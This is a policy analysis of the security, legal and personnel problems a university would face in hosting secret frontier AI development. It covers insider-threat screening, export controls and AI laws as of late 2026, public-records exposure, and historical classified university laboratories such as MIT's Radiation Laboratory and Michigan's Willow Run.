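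**Need-to-know access.** Academic groups normally discuss unfinished work in seminars, and a doctoral student has to show a thesis to examiners and then publish it. A university can delay publication, often by a year or two, but that may be too short to protect a valuable training method. The student also can't use the thesis to apply for academic jobs while it is secret. At worst, a security officer could decide in the student's fourth year that the main chapter is too sensitive to release. The university could avoid this by agreeing on a publishable topic with the student at the start, but that would keep the student away from much of the most interesting work.

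The US National Security Agency introduced two-person approval for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. This would work at a university if the second person felt free to refuse. A doctoral student can't easily refuse a supervisor who controls their funding and writes their references, so the approver should come from outside the research group.

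Monitoring software that flags departures from normal behaviour would probably raise many false alarms at a university, because academics work at odd hours, travel often and start new projects without asking anyone. Professors may also see monitoring as a threat to academic freedom, and at many universities they have a formal say in such policies through a faculty senate. They would have less reason to object if the university monitored only the project's own computers.

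At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory holidays and job rotation, because some misconduct is discovered only when the usual person is away. A professor's sabbatical would not help with this if the professor kept logging in. Protecting whistleblowers, which they recommend starting at ISL2, would be cheaper and suits a university better. The allegations about poor security at Penn State and Georgia Tech came from the universities' own staff.

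**Travel and contact reporting.** An American engineer might have few foreign trips or relationships to report under RAND's stricter security levels, but a student from abroad has parents, school friends and former teachers at home and may visit every summer. The university would have to find the few contacts that matter among the many that don't.

A university can close people's accounts when they leave the project, but they will still know its training methods. Suppose 40 doctoral students work on the project and each stays for five years. Eight leave every year, so after ten years there are 80 former insiders, twice as many as current ones. About 61% of new computing PhDs whose jobs are known go into industry, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, so many of the 80 would work for companies that could use what they know.

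AI companies lose people to rivals too. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets as he left for Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). But unlike a company, which tries to keep its best people, a university is supposed to send its students on to jobs elsewhere.

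Tenure complicates all of these controls. A university could remove a tenured professor from the project, because tenure need not include access to a particular computer, but dismissing the professor usually requires a hearing before colleagues. In March 2025 Indiana University fired Xiaofeng Wang, a tenured computer security researcher, the same day the FBI searched his homes. Faculty members objected that the university had skipped its own procedures. Wang's lawyer said soon afterwards that Wang faced no criminal charges. A university hosting frontier development would need a way to suspend access within minutes and a separate, slower process for deciding whether someone had done anything wrong.

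Other recent university cases are also less clear than Ding's. In 2025 Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, pleaded guilty to smuggling a crop fungus into the country and lying about it. The court sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and the prosecutor conceded that he had no evidence of evil intent. Nobody accused her of taking the university's secrets. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reported in May 2025 that someone posing as a Stanford student had approached women who studied China and offered one of them a trip there. Its sources suspected Chinese intelligence. This case is closer to what a frontier host would worry about, but it is an allegation, and these cases provide little evidence of how often universities lose research to insiders.

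### What a citizenship rule would do

The quickest way to screen people would be to admit only US citizens and permanent residents, but in computer science this would exclude most doctoral students. The table uses autumn 2024 counts from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Graduate students in science, engineering, and health broad fields*.

| US graduate students | Total | On temporary visas | Share |
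|---|---|---|---|
| All science, engineering and health | 818,078 | 314,569 | 38% |
| Computer science, all graduate students | 161,368 | 96,536 | 60% |
| Computer science, doctoral | 24,010 | 14,927 | 62% |
| Electrical and computer engineering, doctoral | 17,774 | 12,310 | 69% |

Newer figures from the Computing Research Association, which also cover Canada, are similar. Nonresidents were 64% of new computer science doctoral students in the 2025–26 academic year.

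The average computer science department in that survey has about 130 doctoral students. If the rule excluded 62% of them, the American rate, about 50 would remain across all branches of the subject, and only some of those would work on large AI models. A citizens-only rule would leave even fewer.

A famous university could still fill a single project. Computing departments received more than 10,800 domestic applications for doctoral places, though many people apply to several departments. But the project would choose from less than a quarter of all applications, and it would lose experienced researchers as well as students. AI Frontiers cites a figure that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The figure is based on where people took their first degree, so some of them may now be American citizens, and others may never have left China.

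Most of the students the rule would turn away would probably have stayed in the country. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2025) found that 73% of people who earned American science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025) argues for keeping these graduates because they are so common in strategically important fields.

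The number of international graduate students fell by 12% in autumn 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and colleges with declines blamed visa problems and travel restrictions, among other things. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) reports that the government has since proposed a $100,000 fee for the programme that lets foreign graduates work temporarily after their degrees. A university that hired only citizens would depend less on these policies, but it would also turn away the international students who still want to come.

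A citizenship rule would have excluded Ding, a Chinese national, but not Snowden, an American, or Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship who took more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. According to the US Department of Justice, Gong stole technology for detecting missile launches, and he received nearly four years in prison. Universities have a serious reason to ask about foreign ties, since a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But a naturalised citizen may have such relatives and a Canadian student may have none, so citizenship is a crude test of that risk.

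The law also limits the restrictions a university can impose on its own. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and bars universities that take federal money from doing so in their programmes. Immigration law generally stops employers from preferring citizens to refugees and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A university could therefore defend a citizens-only rule much more easily if a federal contract required it than if the university chose it.

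### What governments already require

American research-security policy relies mostly on disclosure by researchers. In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed federal agencies to require researchers applying for their funding to disclose foreign jobs, appointments and financial support. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research support must also run a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. The Biden administration kept the policy and published guidelines for these programmes in July 2024.

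Congress added a restriction in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects. Talent programmes recruit scientists and engineers to bring their skills to another country, and the act targets those that involve things like secret contracts or transferring research without permission. Ding applied for a talent plan in Shanghai, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Agencies began requiring grant applicants to take research-security training in 2025.

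These rules are a useful start for a university hosting frontier development, because its administrators already know how to collect disclosures and review foreign travel. Disclosure can also reveal a conflict of interest that an honest researcher had overlooked. But it relies on people telling the truth, and Ding never told Google about his Chinese companies. NSPM-33 also doesn't set rules for who may use a particular computer, and it applies to federally funded research, so a privately funded model could fall outside it.

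Britain vets people more directly. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to work on sensitive subjects. The government introduced the scheme for students in 2007 and extended it to researchers in 2021. It is meant to keep knowledge that could help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons from people who might misuse it. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

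ATAS has a large advantage over a university's own checks because officials can consult intelligence that a university will never see. It also spares the university from deciding which nationalities to distrust. The Foreign Office refused more than 1,000 applicants in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020, according to figures the Guardian published, though part of that rise must come from the scheme's wider scope. But ATAS does not cover what people do after they arrive, and it does not apply to British applicants.

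### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. It also prosecuted academics, often for failing to declare Chinese jobs or grants rather than for stealing anything. Two of those cases badly damaged the initiative's reputation.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, stood trial in 2021 on charges of hiding a position at a Chinese university while he worked on NASA grants. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had falsely told Hu's employers that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury could not reach a verdict, and the judge then acquitted Hu. The university had dismissed him after his arrest and later gave him his job back.

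In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and prosecutors accused him of concealing ties to China when he applied for Department of Energy funding. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not been required to disclose those ties. MIT had supported Chen and paid for his defence.

Some prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, the former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying to the government about payments from a Chinese university. Lieber is an American with no Chinese ancestry, so screening by nationality would have missed him. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no prejudice in its decisions but that the initiative had created a harmful impression of bias.

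The best-known evidence of a chilling effect is a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in 2021 and 2022 by Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues. In it, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. The researchers also found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving American institutions after 2018, but the pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of the increase. Even if the fear is only half as common as the survey suggests, it would be a serious problem for a project that has to recruit from this group.

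People who favour strict screening can fairly say that these were failures of prosecution. A government can bring bad cases about paperwork and still be right that other states want American research, and a university does not need proof of a crime to refuse someone access to a secret model. Opponents answer that screening by nationality pushes talented people towards the countries it is meant to guard against. That argument is strong against screening a whole campus or country, but weaker against screening a single building, because a scientist who can't enter it still has many other good places to work in the United States.

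The Ding case suggests that monitoring conduct would work better than a nationality rule or trust alone. Google knew Ding's nationality when it hired him, but that knowledge was not useful. An unusual upload, a secret company and a false explanation exposed him. A university could look for such conduct in everyone on the project, including citizens and senior professors. It should still consider each person's foreign ties individually, with government help if it can get it.

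### Could a small team work apart from the campus?

Supporters of hosting can reply that most of these difficulties disappear if the rules apply to only a few people. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest measures would affect only small groups.

A university could hire professional engineers to work on the model, on contracts that allow monitoring and don't promise tenure or publication. It could screen them before they started and employ them for longer than a doctoral student stays. Students and professors outside the group would use the model through restricted software. This is a sensible way to protect the model's weights, and an ordinary personnel office could manage much of it.

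Restricting access to a very small group protects algorithmic insights less well than it protects the weights. Everyone who designs the training methods knows some of these insights, even if they can't access the weights. About 100 people worked on Apertus, which was well behind the frontier, and a frontier project would probably need more. Most of those people would have to be in the restricted group, so it would no longer be very small.

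Recruitment might be the hardest part. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota. A university could offer a more pleasant town, but it would be asking people to accept as much secrecy as at a company, and perhaps much more, for less pay. Some would accept because they wanted to work on safety or distrusted the companies, but it is hard to know whether enough would.

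The team could keep some academic features. It would have no shareholders, so it could use computing power on questions that would never make money. Professors could help choose those questions, and outside scholars could test the model and publish their results after a security review. But few students would learn how to build a frontier model there. Most would have to graduate before applying for a job on the team, much as they now do at a company.

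## What do export rules and AI laws require of a university?

An American university that publishes its research can employ people from almost any country without asking the government first. If it agrees to keep a project secret, it loses that freedom for work involving anything on the government's export-control lists. As of December 2026, these lists cover very little of what goes into a frontier model, so export law requires much less of a secret university project than a security specialist would.

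### Exports that never leave the building

Two sets of American export rules matter most. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and know-how, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data. Each set of rules has its own list of controlled items. Something not on the EAR list usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or a forbidden use such as a missile programme.

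A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. According to *Deemed Exports*, an old BIS explanation, the law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, and universities are among the typical applicants for licences. Permanent residents, refugees and others with protected status don't count as foreign nationals under this rule. The release can happen in a conversation, in a training session or when someone opens a source code file. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* gives several such examples, but adds that most university research does not involve deemed exports.

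The EAR and ITAR determine a person's country differently. Suppose a researcher was born an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian citizen. The EAR use the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they treat a release to this researcher as an export to Canada. ITAR count every citizenship the researcher has ever held, including Iranian.

### Why the intention to publish matters

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from open laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, concluded in 1982 that universities were a small part of the problem and that restricting them would do more harm than good. President Reagan largely accepted this in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the government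 should classify federally funded fundamental research if it needs to keep it secret, and otherwise leave it unrestricted unless a statute requires restrictions.

The directive, quoted in Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results are "to be shared broadly within the scientific community", and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in 2001, and according to the National Academies, Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, later did the same. But the policy has never been entirely secure. According to LSU Health New Orleans, an inspector general alarmed many universities in 2004 by recommending a clause for defence contracts that would have ignored the exemption.

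The EAR turn the policy into a rule. They do not apply to technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and "is intended to be published", according to the Code of Federal Regulations section *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). That wording would protect a company that meant to publish as well as a university. The ITAR version is narrower and covers only accredited American institutions that have not accepted government controls on access or publication, according to COGR's *Presentation on Deemed Export Controls*, an older set of slides from an association of research universities.

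A university loses the exemption if it agrees to secrecy. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns staff about contract clauses that bar foreigners or let a sponsor approve publications. According to the University of South Florida's *Basic Info*, restricting access by citizenship is enough to lose the exemption. So a university that let only citizens access its model, as a security measure, would give up its best legal argument for giving noncitizens access.

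Even open research is only partly exempt:

- The exemption covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone hands over so that the research can begin. If a company lent a university controlled software, the university's promise to publish its own results would not free the software.
- It covers information and not equipment, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, and it does not cover research abroad or work with blacklisted parties.
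- Published information has its own exemption, as does ordinary teaching in a listed course, so a professor can explain how large models work to a class full of foreign students.

The exemption is hard to apply to a model that the university means to publish after testing. Researchers may delay publication briefly, without losing the exemption, so that a sponsor can check for its own trade secrets or file a patent. But if the university reserves the right to withhold weights that prove dangerous, it would struggle to claim during training that it intends to publish them. The exemption would return once the university lifted that restriction. A cautious university should therefore assume that it has no exemption until the day it releases the model.

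A university that loses the exemption has to check each item against the export control lists. Only if an item is listed does the university have to get a licence to share it with foreign staff or exclude them from work on it.

### What the rules control in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction applies when chips or computers leave the country or are transferred between people abroad. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security left deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, out of the new chip controls, although older controls on some chip software and know-how stayed in place. Running a program on an American university's GPUs also doesn't teach a foreign student how to design or manufacture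 them.

**Remote access.** For years BIS did not treat remote computing as an export. It gave that opinion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server from abroad, as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Those conditions fit the restricted access that RAND recommends for weights.

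The exception narrowed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than a tenth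 of the computing power of Horizon, the Texas supercomputer.

The rule concerns overseas data centres and Chinese companies, so it has little bearing on a cluster in Texas or Michigan, even one used by Chinese students. It matters more for American universities with campuses abroad and for foreign universities that depend on American chips. It also restores earlier licence requirements for countries including the United Arab Emirates, where MBZUAI is based.

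**Model weights.** The United States also controlled weights for a short time, on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4, at 5×10²⁶, would have been at five times the threshold. Apertus was at one-fifteenth of it, and Horizon would need about 11 months to reach it. BIS chose to control weights because a thief can copy them endlessly and send them anywhere, so a single leak could be permanent.

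The entry did not cover published weights or any unpublished model less capable than the best published one. Developers could also train a published model somewhat further in private without the result becoming subject to the control. The weight control would therefore not have applied to a university that published all its model weights or worked some way behind the frontier.

The rule required a licence to send a frontier model's unpublished weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused one for all but 18 allies. The rule waived the deemed-export requirement for people employed by organisations based in the United States or those allies. But WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the waiver as covering "permanent regular employees" of companies. An engineer at OpenAI would have qualified, but a doctoral student on a fellowship or a visitor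 paid by a foreign university might not have. The rule would probably have been harder on universities than on companies, perhaps unintentionally.

No one ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but that month the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS announced that it would rescind the rule but did not do so for another 18 months, which left lawyers unsure about the parts that restated older requirements. Guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) still answered questions about a 2023 chip requirement that the unenforced rule had moved to a different section.

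The November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the things it removes. No entry on the control list now covers the weights of a general-purpose AI model as such, so export law protects them less than it protects some machine tools.

### A doctoral student on a secret training run

A Chinese citizen on a student visa who joins a secret project to train a frontier model at an American university is a foreign person from a country on the restricted lists. Because the project is secret, the fundamental-research exemption does not apply, and the university has to review what the student would see and use.

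| What the student would receive | Is a licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Time on the university's GPUs | No, because the chips stay in the country and using them does not reveal how to make them |
| Use of the model through restricted software | No, if the student cannot copy the code or the weights |
| The weights themselves | Probably not, since the removal of ECCN 4E091 |
| Training code and methods | Usually not, because most machine-learning code is not on the list |
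| A supplier's confidential chip designs, or specialised tools for breaking into computers | Possibly; the university has to check each against the list |
| Technical data for a weapon | Yes, under ITAR, and for China the State Department normally refuses |

The university could therefore probably let the student work on most of the training run without a licence. It would have to restrict access to a few folders, and its export office would need to know what was in them. Research on a model's hacking or biological abilities needs particular care, because the list covers some cyber tools and some know-how about dangerous pathogens.

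If the student flies home with the weights on a laptop, however, that is an ordinary export. It would be illegal without a licence if the files were going to, for example, a military intelligence agency or certain blacklisted organisations, which include several Chinese universities. It would also be theft if the university had not agreed to it. But the export rules would do little to stop the student from taking home the training methods they remember.

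This is one reading of rules that are less than a month old, and no court has applied them to a training run. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can change the rule afterwards. It can also notify an individual university that a specific transfer needs a licence. A university that based its staffing plan on the November rule would be taking a risk, since a new control on model weights could take effect halfway through a student's doctorate.

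Now that the export control on model weights has been removed, where no licence is needed, a university can't use export law to defend a citizens-only team against a discrimination claim. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that its export checks discriminated against some non-citizens with a right to work.

### How the government enforces these rules

The best-known university case involves J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. Roth studied plasma, an electrically charged gas, and worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with it. A small Knoxville company held the contract, and Roth's laboratory worked under it. Two of his graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, had access to the technical data. The university's export-control officer warned Roth before he travelled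 to China in 2006, but he took project documents with him and had another emailed to him there.

The data fell under ITAR because the Air Force wanted the technology for military drones. Roth argued that he had not known the data was on the munitions list. A jury convicted him in September 2008 of conspiracy and illegal exports, among other charges, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the list.

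The project had tried to divide the work so that an American student handled the restricted data and the Chinese student did not. The division broke down as the two students' work came together, which could easily happen in any small laboratory. If a university hosting frontier AI development relied on colleagues to remember what not to mention, the separation would be unlikely to last through a busy training run.

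The Arms Export Control Act and the law behind the EAR both allow up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations, but universities have paid little in penalties. In 2013 the University of Massachusetts at Lowell agreed to a suspended penalty of $100,000 for sending atmospheric research equipment to Pakistan's blacklisted space agency. In 2021 Princeton paid $54,000 over 37 unlicensed shipments of animal pathogen samples, which it had reported itself. Both cases involved shipments, which customs papers record. Conversations in a laboratory leave less evidence, so the small number of deemed-export cases is a poor measure of how often people break the rule.

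### ETH Zurich's screening

In 2024 ETH Zurich, one of the two institutes behind Apertus, tightened its security screening of applicants to comply with Switzerland's own export and sanctions laws. ETH considers where applicants come from, where they studied, who funds them and what they want to work on. Chinese students objected that this amounted to rejection by nationality. ETH replied that it looks at each case individually and that no single factor decides the outcome.

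The American deemed-export rule restricts who may see a particular technology. ETH instead screens applicants before anyone knows what they will end up seeing. This is simpler to run and catches people earlier, but it will also turn away some who would never have touched anything sensitive. ETH also has to judge applicants without the intelligence files that officials can consult under Britain's ATAS scheme.

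ETH also has reason to care how the US government views its security. Switzerland was not among the 18 allies in the AI Diffusion Rule, so its purchases of large AI clusters would have faced limits that Germany, France and Italy would not have faced. The November 2026 rule does not include Switzerland among the countries that need a licence, but Swiss universities still depend on American chips, and the next rule may be stricter.

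### Do AI laws reach universities?

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Such a model would cost about $100 million to train, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and assuming that cost rises in proportion to the amount of computing. These developers must publish a report when they release a model, notify the state of serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 also created the CalCompute consortium.

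SB 53 has no general exemption for academic research. The revenue test counts all of an organisation's revenue, not just what it earns from AI, so Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year from patients, grants, gifts and tuition, would have the same duties as OpenAI if it trained a large enough model. It is less clear whether the law covers the University of California, because it applies to a "person" who trains a model, and California courts often read that word as excluding the state's own bodies. Oddly, the law may therefore require Stanford, but not the University of California, to explain how it protects its model weights.

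New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. It exempts accredited colleges and universities, but only to the extent that they are engaging in academic research. A professor's experiments plainly qualify. A university that sold access to its model, or trained it for a company that rented the building, would have trouble claiming the exemption for that part of the work. A secret project that never publishes falls somewhere between these cases.

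The European Union's AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. Once a general-purpose model is on the European market, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus used about two thirds of that amount, and Horizon could pass the threshold in 33 days. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, although a university that gave its model away might argue that it was not acting commercially.

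| Law | Training threshold | Position of a university |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Covers private universities; unclear for the state's own |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Exempt to the extent of academic research |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations | Exempt for pure research; covered once the model is on the market |

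The research exemptions make sense for small models, which carry little risk and would otherwise require too much paperwork. They are a poor fit for a secret frontier model, because a thief can steal its weights months before release, and the European duty to protect them may not begin until the model is released. In New York, a university might never have to explain its security to anyone.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. No university is among the six, so the commitments do not bind universities. A university could adopt the same standards once they exist if it wanted a fair comparison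 with the companies, and a government paying for the model could require it to.

### Could a public university keep its files secret?

Public universities, unlike companies and most private universities, are subject to state public-records laws. Every American state has such a law, which lets people request documents from public bodies. In most states the requester need not live there or give a reason, so a rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence officer could send a request through someone whose name would not raise suspicion. The university would then have to release the records or find an exemption.

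Security plans are easier to withhold. California's public records law, for example, exempts records that would reveal weaknesses in a public body's computer systems, and most states protect security arrangements in some way. A university could very probably refuse to hand over its network diagrams or guard rotas.

A public university could probably withhold the weights too, but the legal route varies by state. Ohio exempts unpublished research records of its public universities, which should cover both weights and training methods. California does not treat software written by a public agency as a public record, but it is unsettled whether weights are software, since they are a huge table of numbers that software reads. In 2013 the Sierra Club won a case in the California Supreme Court against Orange County, which had refused to release its digital map of land parcels, arguing that the map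 was part of a computer mapping system. The court decided that the map was data and that the county had to provide it. A requester could argue that weights are data too. The university could still rely on trade-secret law, or persuade a judge that secrecy clearly served the public better than disclosure. A judge seems very unlikely to order the release of a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

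Algorithmic insights are more exposed to disclosure because they turn up in ordinary email. Courts have ruled both ways on whether universities must release climate scientists' emails. In 2014, Virginia's Supreme Court let the University of Virginia withhold those of Michael Mann, a former professor, under an exemption for unpublished research. In Arizona, after years of litigation, the courts ordered the University of Arizona to release thousands of emails from two researchers. A university in a state with weak protection for research would have to keep technical discussion off its ordinary email, and should get the state legislature to pass a specific exemption before training starts.

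No public-records exemption would cover everything. Reporters could probably still obtain much of the construction contract, the electricity bills and the president's correspondence about the project. These records would be useful to the public, which would pay for some of the project, but also moderately useful to a spy, who could learn the names of suppliers and senior staff. In a tenant facility, the outside body would hold most of the sensitive files, so the university would have fewer to protect from disclosure. Moving the project into a separately incorporated institute might also help, but courts in several states apply public-records law to private bodies that do a public agency's work.

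## What does classified research at universities show?

American universities have done secret military research since 1940, and some still do, mostly in off-campus laboratories with their own staff. These laboratories are the best evidence that a university can run a large closed organisation. The drawback is that most of the people who govern the university cannot know what the laboratory is doing, and few of the university's students and professors work there.

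### Secret work on campus during the war

In autumn 1940 a British delegation brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which produced microwaves strong enough for a radar set that would fit in an aircraft. The US government asked MIT to host the laboratory that would develop it into working radar. The founders called it the Radiation Laboratory, partly so outsiders would take it for a nuclear physics group. By 1945 the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people, and it designed about half of the radar the United States used in the war.

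MIT housed the Radiation Laboratory on its campus, partly in hastily built wooden buildings. Most of the scientists came from other universities and expected to return after the war. The laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and its staff then published much of what they had learned in 28 volumes. Secrecy was easier to accept because it was temporary and the country was at war. A university hosting frontier AI development in peacetime could not count on people accepting secrecy as readily.

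Wartime campuses failed to keep everything secret. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a disused sports field. In 1944, counter-intelligence agents saw one of its chemists, Clarence Hiskey, meeting a Soviet spy. The army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to the far north instead of arresting him. Most employers could not remove a suspected spy this way. Hiskey was never convicted of espionage.

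Johns Hopkins University founded the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in 1942 and developed the proximity fuze there, which makes a shell explode when it gets close to its target. In 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an army inspector at a company that manufactured the fuzes, gave a complete one to the Soviet Union. Even perfect security at the university would not have prevented this leak.

### Willow Run

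The University of Michigan held more than thirty classified contracts during the war, and its professors did the work in their ordinary laboratories. Afterwards, the university wanted to keep the military money but move the classified work away from its students. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Rohde is a historian at Michigan, and the study is partly an argument against the university's current plan with Los Alamos.

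In 1946 the University of Michigan set up the Willow Run Laboratories at an airport about fifteen miles from central Ann Arbor, in a factory where Ford had built bombers. The federal government sold it the site for $1, on the understanding that it would do military research there. The university owned and ran the laboratories, an early example of a separate institute, but did not let their researchers join the faculty. The laboratories worked only on defence, and most of the work was classified. It covered missiles, radar and infrared surveillance, including sensors that could detect people in jungles and caves.

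A committee of university officials with security clearances could review the laboratories' contracts and results. This oversight was real, but the laboratories still had little academic purpose. In 1949 their director complained that they contributed nothing to the university's teaching. Professors had little interest in such applied work, and the laboratories suffered from low morale and high turnover.

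In the 1950s the university asked a committee of science and engineering professors to review the arrangement. They could not "agree on any basic justification" for it. This is stronger evidence than the same view from other faculty would have been, because scientists and engineers were the most likely to see value in building missiles. The committee considered separating the laboratories from the university but decided against it because of the money they brought in. A single missile contract was worth $9 million in 1956, or about $112 million today.

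The committee recommended closer ties instead. The university gave a few Willow Run researchers joint appointments and set aside $250,000 from a surveillance contract called Project Michigan for grants to professors. Physicists and engineers applied, and so did psychologists and philosophers, who described their existing interests in terms of battlefield surveillance. Defence officials called this "painting projects blue". Rohde thinks such money gradually shifts whole fields towards military problems. A more forgiving reading is that professors got paid for research they would have done anyway. Both probably happened, and it is hard to tell from the grant applications which was more common.

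Separation from campus also hurt the laboratories. Their leaders repeatedly warned that it made good people hard to recruit. When Willow Run's experts tried to share their sensing technology with the university's environmental scientists, who could have used it to spot oil spills and crop disease, the military sponsors blocked them.

The Vietnam War turned this discomfort into a public fight. Willow Run staff travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the armed forces use the sensors. In 1968 the regents and the faculty senate adopted rules against research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, and against most contracts that let a sponsor approve publications. In 1972 the regents cut the university's ties to the laboratories, which continued as an independent non-profit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan.

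Rohde writes that the break harmed neither the university's scholarship nor national security. The claim about scholarship is plausible, but the one about national security is hard to test because the laboratories kept working under another owner.

### What universities gave up around 1970, and what they kept

In April 1969, Stanford students spent nine days occupying the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified research on campus. Stanford agreed to end classified work there. The protesters also objected to war research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory the university owned, and many wanted Stanford to control it more tightly. The trustees instead made SRI independent in 1970, and its military research continued outside Stanford's control.

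MIT had a similar problem with its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. After large protests in 1969, MIT decided to give up the laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973. Draper is still within walking distance of the campus and still takes MIT graduate students, so MIT evidently kept some of the academic benefit without owning the laboratory.

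The worst violence was at the University of Wisconsin, where in August 1970 four men blew up a van full of fertiliser and fuel oil outside the building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no connection with the center, and damaged the physics department much more than the center itself. Some people already regard frontier AI as a threat to everyone, so a university that put it in a shared building would have to consider the risk that an attack would pose to the other people there.

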